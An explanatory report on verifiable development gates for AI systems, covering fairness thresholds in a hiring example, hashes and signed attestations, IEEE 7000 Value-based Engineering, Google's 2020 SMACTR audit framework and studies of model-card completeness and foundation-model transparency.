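# Verifiable gates in AI development and the documents that tie them to ethical requirements

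## What a development gate is and what its evidence must show

A development gate is a point in building a software system where work may not proceed until someone has made a named check and recorded a decision. Most gates check ordinary things, such as whether a new version still starts up. A gate can also check whether the system meets an ethical requirement, which says what a system must or must not do and is derived from a value such as fairness or privacy. For example, nobody could check "our hiring software is fair" as it stands, but that value could lead to the requirement that the software must not pick women for interview at a much lower rate than men. The requirement is still loose, but it is clear what would count as breaking it.

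A gate always checks an artefact, which is a particular thing the engineers made or used, such as a dataset, a piece of code, a trained model, a test report or a log. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers. A training program adjusts the numbers by working through examples, such as past job applications, and the finished file can then be used to score new applications. Retraining produces a different file, which may behave differently even if the product keeps its name. There are many details to track. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), which concerns a standard ingredients list for AI systems, includes fields for a dataset's size and origin, the anonymisation method, the training settings, the metric and its decision threshold, and any known bias.

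Traceability means recorded links that let a reader go from a requirement to the artefacts and tests that answer it, and back. *Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability* (2026) gives an automotive example with 535 artefacts from six subsystems, including emergency braking and battery management. Links connect 83 system requirements to the 128 software requirements that spell them out, and those to the 124 components that implement them. Requirements and components also link to 200 test specifications. An engineer can follow the links back from a braking test to find out why it exists, and can easily spot gaps where a requirement has no test.

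Evidence means the records that a developer offers to show that the system met a requirement or that the team applied the gate. These are separate claims, because a model may be fair even if nobody checked it, and a team may apply its gate faithfully but use a test that misses unfairness.

### From a value to a signed decision

Suppose a company trains a model to choose job applicants for interview, and the model must pass a fairness gate before release. The file for that gate should contain seven items, each linked to the next.

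| Link | In the hiring example |
|---|---|
| Value | Fairness between men and women |
| Requirement | The model must not select one group at a much lower rate than the other |
| Measure | The lower selection rate divided by the higher |
| Threshold | At least 0.80 |
| Test on a named version | Version 1, run on 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants |
| Decision | Release or block |
| Signature | The responsible manager signs and dates the decision |

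Version 1 selects 300 of the 1,000 men and 216 of the 1,000 women. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.216, so the ratio is 0.72 and the gate blocks the release. After the team retrains, version 2 selects 300 men and 255 women. The ratio is now 0.255 / 0.30 = 0.85, and version 2 passes.

The 0.80 threshold is only an illustration. It matches the "four-fifths rule" in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines, EEOC (1978), under which federal agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the rule was never a legal test of discrimination, and courts have mostly declined to treat it as one. Its status as a rule of thumb is now in doubt too. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines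 rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review.

A test report can identify the model file it covers by quoting the file's hash, a short string that a public formula computes from the file's contents. A label such as "Version 2" is less reliable because anyone can put it on any file. The same file always produces the same hash. Under the hash standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), any change to the contents will almost certainly produce a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match a given one. Anyone who later holds the released file can therefore recompute its hash and compare it with the one in the report.

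A digital signature ties a document to a signer. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* lists its uses as detecting later changes, authenticating the signer, and giving the recipient evidence to show a third party if the signer denies having signed. An attestation is a signed statement that a given step took place on a given artefact. Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether the contents are true. An unfair model can be hashed like any other, and if the manager signs a report of 0.85 when the test gave 0.72, the signature will still verify.

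### Four questions for a complete-looking file

Suppose the company hands over its file for version 2, with the requirement, a test report showing 0.85, a version name and a signed approval. Every page is there. Whether the gate worked depends on four questions:

1. Does the check measure the requirement?
2. Did the team run it in full and on time?
3. Did the team run it on the artefact it released?
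4. Did the result decide what happened next?

The selection ratio is a poor measure because a model that ignored the applications and picked people at random would select about the same share of men and women. It would pass the gate despite being useless for hiring. Raghavan and Kim object that tests of this kind consider only who is selected, not whether the selections were right. That can matter for fairness as well as accuracy. Suppose 400 of the men and 400 of the women would do the job well, and version 2 selects 240 of those men but only 160 of those women. The selection ratio is still 0.85 because version 2 also selects 95 women who would do badly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes another measure, the equal opportunity difference, which is the share of suitable women selected minus the share of suitable men selected. Here it is 0.40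 − 0.60 = −0.20, so version 2 does badly on this measure.

The other measure would not necessarily have been a better choice, because somebody has to decide which applicants count as suitable, usually from past records. If past managers marked women down unfairly, those records carry the unfairness into the test. Selection-rate tests need no such records, which Raghavan and Kim count as a real advantage. They suggest using several measures together during development, when the developer still has the outcome data.

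The ratio also depends on the applicants in the test. Version 1 failed, but it would pass the gate if fifty excellent female applicants were added to the test data and the model picked them all. It would then select 266 of 1,050 women, raising the ratio to 0.84 with no change to the model. Even when the test data hasn't been padded this way, a difference small enough to pass the four-fifths threshold may still be adverse impact under the EEOC guidelines if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. If men and women had the same chance of selection, a gap as wide as 300 against 255 would occur by chance only about one time in forty.

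A gate can miss bias if its test is unrealistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen résumés that differed only in signals of race and gender. The models showed very little bias when given a simple prompt and an instruction to avoid it. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white and female over male candidates. A gate based on the simple test would have passed those models. A gate can also miss bias if it compares too few groups. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares language models with a hiring product called Match Score, and favours the product. In its tests, GPT-4o treated men and women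 almost equally, yet every language model fell below 0.80 for some combination of race and gender.

A test that was never run can be hard to notice in a file. Someone can copy the 0.85 from an earlier release's report and change the date, and no page is missing. A test can also cover too few people. If it covers ten men and ten women, and the model picks three of the men and two of the women, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.67. If the model picks one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio is again 0.67, but in the women's favor. Raghavan and Kim use this example to show how little the ratio means on small numbers.

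The test must also come before the approval. If the approval is dated Monday and the test log Wednesday, the test cannot have informed the approval. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, makes this ordering one of the conditions for a justified release, and found no platform or framework that checks it. So besides the ratio, an assessor (a person or body outside the development team who examines whether the team applied its gates) needs the start and finish times, the number of applicants, and the raw list of who was selected. An automated gate can log all of these as it runs.

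**The test may cover a different version from the one released**, because teams keep working while the paperwork is under way. The hiring team tests version 2, notices a bug in how the model reads dates, retrains it, and releases the result under the old name with the old report attached. The new model might select 255 women or 200, and nobody knows which. Azarang describes a real release process that had a blocking gate but didn't properly record which system had been tested. The field for the system's identity was empty in all fourteen evidence records, and the one identifier that survived was the same for two different releases. None of the process's own checks flagged the problem.

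A matching hash can also cover too little of the system. The hiring model gives each applicant a score, and a separate settings file holds the cut-off for an interview. If the cut-off is raised after the test, perhaps only 100 men and 70 women get through. The ratio is then 0.70, although the model file hasn't changed. Azarang therefore asks for an identity that covers everything that shapes the system's behaviour, including instructions and settings. Azarang reviewed the documentation of 47 platforms that build, release or serve software and AI models, and found none that records a hash of that whole bundle by default. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for AI models and agents do keep fixed versions of it, but identify them by a numbered label rather than a hash.

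**Someone can overrule a failed result.** Suppose the file contains version 1's actual failing score of 0.72, followed by a signed page that reads "approved for release". The test measured something sensible, covered all 2,000 applicants and used the right version, but the failed result didn't prevent approval. More subtly, someone could lower the threshold to 0.70 after seeing the result, which would make the file consistent. Only a record of the threshold dated before the test would expose the change.

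Overruling a result is sometimes justified. Under the EEOC guidelines, an employer may keep a selection procedure with adverse impact if a proper study shows that the procedure is valid for the job. The file should then name who had the authority to make the exception and give the reason. It should also record every attempt to pass the gate. Raghavan and Kim report that developers often remove the data attributes behind a disparity, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. This may be a sincere search for a fairer model, but after twenty attempts on the same 2,000 applicants, part of the final 0.85 may be luck, and an assessor cannot tell if the file contains only the last attempt. The record of version 1 being stopped is also worth keeping because it is the most direct sign that this gate can stop a model.

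Azarang's scale of gates, from 0 to 4, helps place the failures of identity and authority. At 0 there is no gate. At 1 a person with authority approves, but no evidence is required. At 2 an automated test must pass, but nothing ties the result to an exact file. At 3 the result is bound to a hash, and at 4 the approval refers to that hash. The scale does not assess the quality of the measure, so a gate could score 4 with the lottery model.

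### Who made the record

The hiring file might contain a memo from the team, a log from the machine that ran the test, and a report from an outside assessor. Even if all three give the same 0.85, they don't deserve equal trust. The team can write its memo at any time, even just before an inspection. The log is harder to fabricate because the machine writes it during the run, but the team usually administers the machine, and whoever controls the test script can change what it counts or delete failed runs.

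Financial auditors have long ranked evidence by reliability, and their rules carry over fairly well to development gates. Under *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone, and evidence auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. A company's own information is more reliable if the company has effective controls over it. Asking the staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works, so the hiring gate can't rely only on the manager's assurance that "we always run the fairness test".

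The strongest check an outsider can make is to repeat the test independently, which auditors call reperformance. The assessor takes the released model, confirms that its hash matches the one in the report, runs it on the same 2,000 applications with the same cut-off, and counts the men and women selected. If the counts are 300 men and 255 women, the assessor no longer has to take the team's word for the ratio. But a successful rerun in June does not show that anyone ran the test in March, before the release, or that a bad result would have stopped the release. The assessor still depends on dated records from the time for that. And if the company supplied the 2,000 applications, they may include fifty hand-picked women. Because of this kind of risk, the PCAOB requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of company data, or the controls over it, before relying on it.

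Reperformance also requires access to the model, which a company may refuse to give an outsider for fear of losing trade secrets. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) describes cryptographic and hardware-backed methods that could let an outsider confirm a test result, or confirm that the model in use is the one an auditor examined, without seeing the model. The paper lists this as an open problem, largely because the methods still require so much extra computation.

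## How the IEEE 7000 standard turns values into requirements that can be checked

The hiring example began with its requirement already written. In a real project, someone first has to decide which values matter for the system and state them precisely enough to test. IEEE 7000 is a standard for this early stage. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, approved it in June 2021 after five years of drafting. The method built around it, Value-based Engineering, was developed mainly by Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, who was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard. The case studies below also come from her institute, so they show how the method works when its designers apply it.

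In the most detailed case study, *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering*, Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar (2019) tried a draft of the standard on an Austrian start-up they call TM. TM planned to let patients talk to a doctor by video and get a first diagnosis, a sick note or a referral. Its selling point was a database of specialists that other doctors had recommended.

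### From a business plan to a ranked list of values

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of the standard, sets out five processes, each with its own outputs.

In context exploration, the first step, the team describes what the system will do, where its data will go, and whom it will affect, including people who never use it. The team produces a concept of operations (a broad outline of the system and its setting), a list of stakeholders, and an estimate of how much control the company has over its partners' systems. The researchers rated TM's control over its cloud host as high, because TM had budgeted for regular audits, and its control over the video-chat provider as low, because the available providers offered only standard contracts. They also described TM as if it had already succeeded and was supplying 30–40% of a recommended specialist's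 business.

The second process elicits and ranks values. Participants answer three questions, each taken from a moral theory. What good and bad consequences would the system have if many people used it (utilitarianism)? How would it change the character of the people it affects in the long run (virtue ethics)? Which of the values at stake do team members think are so important that they want society to keep them (duty ethics)? If the system is meant for a culture with its own ethical tradition, the team can add a fourth question from that tradition.

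TM's business plan listed 12 values, such as efficiency, convenience and security. Eighteen pairs of master's students then worked through the questions, imagining themselves as patients, doctors and others. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, report that the students identified 214 possible negative effects on values and 253 positive ones. After removing duplicates, the researchers sorted the remaining 93 values into 14 clusters. Each cluster has a core value, such as trust or privacy, and a set of "value qualities", the specific ways the system might support or undermine it. For privacy, these included losing control over one's health data, weak security and, on the positive side, the chance to ask anonymously about an embarrassing condition.

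Executives and stakeholders then rank the clusters. The standard gives seven criteria for this, including that stakeholders agree the system is good for society and that the organisation does not use people merely as a means to an end. TM's chief executive put equality first, reasoning that everyone should have access to a good specialist. The researchers later moved privacy above trust because European data protection law is strict about health data. This process produces the list of values, the clusters, the ranking, and a short statement of priorities for the chief executive to sign.

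### From privacy to a consent screen

The third process defines the requirements. Stakeholders rarely mention every aspect of a value, so a specialist fills the gaps from the law and the ethical literature. For TM's privacy cluster, Spiekermann and Winkler derive four requirements from the example of informed consent. TM must describe its data processing in terms patients understand, obtain consent that is truly voluntary, make it easy to decline, and guard against people agreeing to something they don't understand.

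The standard defines ethical value requirements as organisational or technical requirements that serve a value found in the earlier steps. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) gives an example in which the information must be "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople". An engineer cannot test this requirement until someone specifies what laypeople must comprehend and sets a threshold for how many must comprehend it.

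In the fourth process, risk-based design, the team asks what could stop the system from meeting each requirement. Every realistic threat gets a control, which is a system requirement that counters it. Spiekermann and Winkler complain, for instance, of companies whose consent form covers half the screen until the user agrees. The whole chain for TM might look like this:

| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
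| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Informed consent |
| Ethical value requirement | Patients can easily give or refuse consent, using information a layperson understands |
| Threshold | In a trial, at least 45 of 50 new patients can say who will receive their data and how to refuse |
| Threat | The consent form blocks the screen until the patient agrees |
| System requirement | A "Refuse" button appears on the first screen, is as large as "Agree", and works with one click |

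The threshold and the button are only examples, but they show how specific a requirement must be before it can be checked. A script could check the button on every new version of the software. The trial needs fifty people and would have to be repeated whenever the wording changed.

Privacy at TM would also get stricter treatment. When a failure could break the law or harm someone's life or health, the team estimates each threat's likelihood and potential damage, chooses a control to match, and records the remaining risk.

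Many ethical value requirements involve no software. Spiekermann and Winkler give five for equality at TM, all organisational. For example, TM would need a network of specialists willing to treat poor patients at an affordable price, since a referral is no use to someone who can't pay for the appointment. An automated gate on the code could not check whether this network exists.

The fifth process, transparency management, keeps all of this in a Value Register. Its numbered entries let a reader trace the button back to privacy, or find everything that serves privacy. The register also records who took part and where they disagreed, and it holds the signatures of the executives who endorsed the priorities and the engineers who accepted each level of risk. Spiekermann and Winkler point to Volkswagen, where it took months to find out who had decided to build the software that falsified emissions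 figures. They add that if nobody is willing to sign a decision, the team should probably rethink it.

The team starts the IEEE 7000 value register before there is a system to inspect, whereas Google's 2020 internal audit framework collects its documents during an audit. However, each numbered entry in the register identifies a requirement, not a file, so an assessor would still need a test log and a hash to find out which version of a consent screen, for example, passed.

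### What the case studies found

The method makes people think of more things that could go wrong. Spiekermann and Winkler report that, across three case studies, participants each identified 16 to 19 values on average and found ten times as many potential harms to values as ordinary development approaches do. The technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform that also tried the method, estimated that it changed 80 to 85% of how one designs a system and said he would use it again.

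These figures need some care because the TM participants were students playing roles, and the harms they imagined may never happen. The counts also depend on who does the sorting. The 2019 study lists 93 values for TM, with "self-care" and "self-caring" as separate entries, while the 2022 article gives 54 unique violations and 63 promoted values for a Viennese telemedicine start-up. More importantly, the figures don't measure whether a product built this way treats people better.

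Another exercise involved an app that tracks older customers inside a fashion shop. Students who first read a standard list of values named privacy as the most important issue. Those who instead talked to the customers in the shop named helpfulness, because the customers were happy to share their location if it brought a sales assistant quickly. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that lists prime people, so teams should not start from one. They may be right, but the second group's visit to the shop could explain the difference just as well.

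The students had warned that ranking specialists could breed envy and distrust among doctors. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, TM's chief executive heard this a year into the project and did not want to believe it. He spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations, and dropped the ranking after they declined to cooperate. This is only one case, told by the method's designers, but the exercise seems to have found a real problem early enough to have saved a year. However, the finding did not determine what TM did next, and whether it does is the fourth question for any gate. The method requires teams to actively consider not building the product at all, but at TM that decision was made by the founder whose idea was under review.

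### Requirements too loose to check

Some early entries in the TM study, such as "+ patient anonymity" and "− doctor sincerity", give only a direction. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend but do not require adding minimum thresholds so that someone can later validate the system, so a team could keep terms like "easy" and "appropriate" without setting thresholds for them.

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter rule. Every ethical requirement must come with acceptance criteria, so that a person or a machine can later check whether the system meets it, and the team should revise or remove any requirement that can't be checked. This "verifiable ethical requirement" is one of the catalogue's patterns, which are reusable solutions to common problems in building AI responsibly, drawn from a review of 205 academic and 69 other sources. A related pattern,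 ethical acceptance testing, turns the criteria into tests that the customer and the developers agree on, with a history of who fixed which problem and how.

Applying the pattern to TM would mean rewriting "+ patient anonymity" as something like "a patient can complete a first consultation without giving a name", which is a clear improvement. The option to remove a requirement is more worrying, because a team that finds empathy hard to check can delete it and then pass every remaining test. The researchers in the TM study similarly dropped value qualities that the company could not influence. Both kinds of deletion may be sensible, but the register should show what was removed and why. Otherwise an assessor who sees that every test was passed won't know that the hardest requirement is missing.

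### Whether dignity survives being measured

The main objection to this approach is that values such as dignity and autonomy lose their meaning once they become a metric. Suppose TM measured empathy by the length of a consultation. A doctor who read from a script for fifteen minutes would pass, while a kind doctor who needed only five would fail. The kind doctor would soon start stretching out calls to meet the required length rather than to show empathy.

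Spiekermann and Winkler reject purely quantitative ratings after launch as proof that a product is ethical, because one user may appreciate the privacy a system offers while another doesn't notice it. They recommend collecting narratives and experiences instead. Lu and colleagues also accept that some requirements, such as those about human-centred values, are hard to validate quantitatively.

A check does not have to be numerical. One of TM's worries was that doctors might take less care with uninsured patients, and Spiekermann and Winkler suggest leaving insurance status off the doctor's screen. A tester can confirm this by opening a few patient records. The check covers only one route to unequal treatment, since a doctor could still ask about insurance. To check for unequal treatment that remains, TM could interview uninsured patients and have two outsiders read the transcripts, judge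 whether anyone had been treated dismissively, and write down their reasons. People would argue about the verdict, but another reader could return to the same transcripts and disagree on specific grounds. This review is slower than using a metric, but it can still serve as a gate.

The second half of their reply is weaker. They argue that observing the engineers' effort can demonstrate that a system is ethical, and they call the register "the objective proof of that intent". The register may well be good evidence of intent, but a conscientious team can still build a service that patients find demeaning, however thorough the paperwork.

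The TM study also suggests that values can disappear long before anyone tries to measure them. The students named 93 values, including dignity and autonomy, but neither of these became one of the 14 core values, which the researchers picked mainly by how often each value came up. Spiekermann and Winkler themselves warn that frequent values can overshadow more essential ones, and tell the specialist to use judgement and confirm the selection with stakeholders.

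That leaves a lot to the people who rank the values. Raper and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *EKIP*, make this criticism of value-sensitive design, the older approach from which Spiekermann's method grew. They argue that interviews cannot capture every value, that the values people name will conflict, and that without strict oversight the choice between them could become "nothing more than a series of prejudices". IEEE 7000 at least has a ranking step with written criteria and named people. Yet at TM the researchers recommended putting knowledge first, which meant a platform where doctors share patient data to help each other with difficult cases, while the chief executive chose equality, which meant storing as little patient data as possible. The same method and the same students' answers thus led to nearly opposite requirements for data, and either set would have been traceable to a value.

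Raper and Coeckelbergh prefer to derive requirements from workshops about a system's implications for the people it affects. In their example, a tool for predicting diabetes must accommodate patients whose diet varies from day to day. This requirement is sensible, but it would also fail the catalogue's test until someone specified how much variation the tool must handle and how accurate it must stay.

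### What conformity proves, and who uses the standard

A company that follows IEEE 7000 properly can show that it consulted people about values, ranked those values, and traced the results into its design, but this does not by itself show that the product is fair or private. The standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy, according to a summary by Nimonik, a catalogue of standards. It has no equivalent of the 0.80 threshold, so two hiring companies could both follow the process and settle on different ratios. ISO/IEC/IEEE also warn that complying with the standard is not the same as complying with the law. Even when a system meets all its requirements, showing that it is acceptable overall takes a separate argument of the kind the PRAISE pattern lays out.

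The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in November 2022, and IEEE (2021) lists it as active and free to download, with no revision under way. There is less evidence that it is used. In October 2024 the City of Vienna announced that it would apply Value-based Engineering to its web portal, mein.wien, and aim for at least one certification against the standard. Since July 2024 Austrian Standards, the national standards body, has offered a certificate for individuals who can demonstrate competence in the method. The certificate does not cover the products these individuals work on, so an assessor should still ask to see the Value Register and the test results.

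## Google's 2020 internal audit framework and its stage documents

A Value Register records what a team meant to build, but someone still has to compare those intentions with the system before release. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving this job to a team of auditors inside the company. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google, and the ninth, Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, which has Google as a partner. The framework is called SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

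The auditors start while the product is still in development and judge it against the company's own AI principles. At least 63 initiatives had published such principles by then, and critics complained that they were vague and held nobody to account. Raji and colleagues responded by treating each principle as something a product could fail to meet and looking for possible failures before launch.

### The five stages and their documents

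| Stage | Documents | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements, statement of AI principles | Product team |
| | Ethical review of the use case, social impact assessment | Auditors |
| Mapping | Stakeholder map, overview of the engineering system, interview findings, first failure analysis | Auditors, with help from product and engineering staff |
| Artefact collection | Model cards, datasheets | Product team |
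| | Audit checklist | Auditors |
| Testing | Results of adversarial tests, ethical risk chart | Auditors |
| Reflection | Plan for reducing the risks | Auditors and engineers together |
| | Design history file | Collected from all of the above |
| | Summary report | Auditors |

Scoping consists mostly of reviewing documents. The auditors read the product requirements, look at similar products elsewhere, and work out whom the system might harm and how badly. Raji and colleagues want the ethical review to include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers often cannot see their own assumptions.

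In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built each part of the system and interview them. Engineers make many small decisions, such as which dataset to use, that seem sensible on their own but can add up to a harmful product. The interviewers should also note what the team's metrics leave out. A team that prefers false alarms to missed cases has made a value judgment, even if it discussed the choice only as a technical setting.

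Next the auditors use a checklist to confirm that the team has produced all the required documents. The two most important are the model card and the datasheet. A model card briefly describes how the developers built a model, what they intend it for, what data they tested it on, and how it behaves for different groups of people. A datasheet, named after the sheets that come with electronic components, explains how the developers collected a dataset, whether the data concern people, and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting them. Five of the nine SMACTR authors, including Raji, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, had co-written the paper that introduced model cards, and Gebru had worked on datasheets too.

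If a document is missing, the auditors may write it themselves or tell the team to write it retroactively. This is practical but produces weaker evidence, because a datasheet written the week of the audit depends on what people remember about collecting the data, perhaps years earlier. The file should therefore include each document's author and the date it was written.

In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed. They then chart each risk by its likelihood, estimated from the tests, and its severity, taken from the earlier stages. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles, agree with the engineers on what to fix, and report to leadership.

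### What the framework borrows from older industries

The list of possible failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard method in aerospace and many other engineering fields. Engineers list how each part of a design could fail, why, what would happen, and how anyone would notice. They then score each failure and work on the worst first. Northwestern University's *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a baby monitor whose plastic housing breaks because of a manufacturing defect, leaving sharp edges or small pieces. This failure has a severity of 3 and a frequency of 1, for a score of 3, and the remedy is to inspect the housing before packaging.

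*An critical assessment of the concepts used by Raji et al. (2020)*, a student thesis, describes another version of FMEA, which multiplies scores from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection. Multiplying can produce odd rankings, because a rare failure that could kill someone (severity 10, likelihood 2) scores the same as a constant nuisance (severity 2, likelihood 10) if both are equally easy to detect. Raji and colleagues use the labels "high", "mid" and "low" instead of numbers. They rank risks that are both likely and dangerous highest, but give no rule for ranking a rare disaster against a frequent nuisance. As far as they knew, nobody had yet applied FMEA to the ethical risks of a large AI product.

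The design history file comes from medicine, where US federal regulations require device makers to document every stage of development, including the design's requirements, reviews, tests and later changes, and to keep the evidence in one file. The amount of control depends on the intended use, so a brain implant needs far more than a tongue depressor. Likewise, an algorithm that finds cats in photographs would need much stricter control if a hospital used it to find tumours. Raji and colleagues' version of the file should let a reader reconstruct the key decisions in a system's development. It goes further than the Value Register because it includes what the team built and the test results. However, the framework has no rule for identifying the exact version of the model that the auditors tested.

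Raji and colleagues want people who audit AI to have the same access as internal financial auditors, who can now usually see any record and question any employee. They take this idea from the history of finance. When companies first computerised their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept checking by hand, working "around the computer". After a large fraud and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s, companies built more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors had to examine the systems themselves.

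These industries mostly settle requirements before they build, whereas AI teams change their products constantly. Raji and colleagues admit that an audit is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", but they consider the slowness useful when the stakes are high. The larger concern in the student thesis is the time developers would have to spend at the start, though the thesis also points out that some of the work, such as listing stakeholders, overlaps with what they already do.

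### Company X and its two clients

Raji and colleagues illustrate the framework with a fictional consulting firm, Company X, that builds custom AI systems. The firm's five principles concern transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. It has two clients: one wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and the other, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., owns photo booths and wants a camera that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

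At the scoping stage, the photo booth seems nearly harmless, since the worst outcome is a customer who feels annoyed or excluded. Mistakes by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family. Mapping adds detail to both. False alarms from the screening tool would overwhelm staff and could separate families that might have recovered, while a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The booth's smile detector would tend to fail people whose expressions differ from those it was built to recognize, such as some autistic people or customers from cultures where people don't smile for formal photographs, so a problem that had looked like inconvenience now falls under the fairness principle.

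The smile detector is trained on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, and the dataset's datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in it are aged 45 or under. The model card lists the risk that someone will treat a smile as proof of happiness. To test the products, the auditors might alter photographs to confuse the smile detector, and give the screening tool a range of family profiles to see whether it associates race or poverty with abuse. Both products also put privacy at risk, because the screening tool handles children's records and the smile detector handles faces.

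The two risk charts would support different decisions. The booth's failures may be common, but they are mild and the team can reduce them. Company X could retrain the model on more varied faces, ask customers for permission on the screen, leave the automatic trigger off by default, and explain how it stores the photographs. Raji and colleagues think it could then confidently go ahead. They suggest that the company might delay or even cancel the screening tool, because the harm is so serious and the team may not be able to make the necessary fixes.

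These two outcomes are sensible, but the photo booth would not pass all four questions for a gate. The account describes no second round of tests between retraining and approval. The fairness check also has no threshold. Raji and colleagues ask how close to parity a model's performance across groups must be, and suggest only that the field could develop limits like those in safety engineering. An auditor could therefore find a performance gap between younger and older customers and have no rule for deciding whether it is too large.

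Company X also decides which of its products to audit. Raji and colleagues leave that choice outside the framework, and they allow a lighter version of the process for companies that want a less thorough assessment. An outsider reading an audit report would need to know which steps the auditors skipped and whether the company released a riskier product without an audit.

### How complete model cards are in practice

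Company X's auditors have a model card and a datasheet to work from, but many real models have neither. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that only 67% of the roughly two million models on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models, had a card. Half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words, which leaves little room for test results by age or gender.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) studied the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used an automated tool to turn each model's page into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the model's ingredients. About 73% of the models had a licence listed, but only 39% had a named dataset, 25% had training settings, 17% had technical limitations and 10% had a safety-risk assessment. The average completeness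 score across all the model-card information was 19.5%.

The tool probably caused some of the gaps. It found no intended use, ethical considerations or performance metric for any of the 97,940 models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), an analysis of 100 Hugging Face cards, reports that over 90% included evaluation metrics. The two samples differ, but not enough to explain a zero. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear, so the figures for limitations and safety may also be too low.

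A filled field can be just as misleading. Almost every model had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text. An auditor who used the SMACTR checklist only to confirm that documents exist would have accepted nearly all of them. Raji and colleagues offer a partial remedy from aviation, where good checklists avoid yes-or-no questions and ask engineers to describe what they did.

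It is hard to tell whether documentation is improving. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 Hugging Face models, in which training data was disclosed for 14% and bias was reported on for 18%. The newer figure of 39% for datasets is much higher, but Erfan and colleagues left out the least-downloaded models, which may well have the worst documentation. They also found that 49% of models with both a linked research paper and a named dataset had documented technical limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither.

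The large AI companies have more staff to write documents, but many publish little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information about their practices and flagship models as of May 2025. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

| Type of information | Average score |
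|---|---|
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |
| How the company releases and updates the model | 69% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Basic facts about the model | 38% |
| Safeguards in the model itself | 37% |
| Risks | 32% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Computing power used in training | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and for what | 25% |
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% |

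Wan and colleagues observe that many companies publish a model card or technical report that omits essential facts about the model, such as its size. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at launch. Only IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts to repeat its risk tests. Six companies had no public rule for naming and retiring versions, so a customer reading a test report may not know whether it covers the model they are using.

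The average in 2024 was 58, but this does not show that companies became that much more secretive in a year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* cautions that the criteria changed, and only nine of the 100 items stayed the same. Some individual cases are clearer evidence of decline. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but it stopped in 2025.

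Companies seem to have considerable choice about how much they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest for information on data, computing power and other inputs. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's score depends mostly on how much it cares about transparency. Ongoing copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to withhold information about training data, but IBM earned every available point on the subject. The EU AI Act limits this choice by making some documents compulsory.

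### Auditors on the company's payroll

All these measurements cover what companies publish. An auditor on the staff may find much fuller records, which is a large part of Raji and colleagues' case for internal audits. Outside auditors can often only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. They cannot see the training data or earlier versions of the model, and they usually begin after launch, when the system has already affected people. A staff auditor can notice that a smile detector was trained on too few older faces while there is still time to add more.

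Because the auditors work for the company they audit, they may hesitate to delay a product that their employer badly wants to sell, or they may understate its problems. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share the company's interests, and warn that audits could turn into reputation management. They also note that internal audits in aviation, pharmaceuticals and similar industries are only one part of a wider system of checks.

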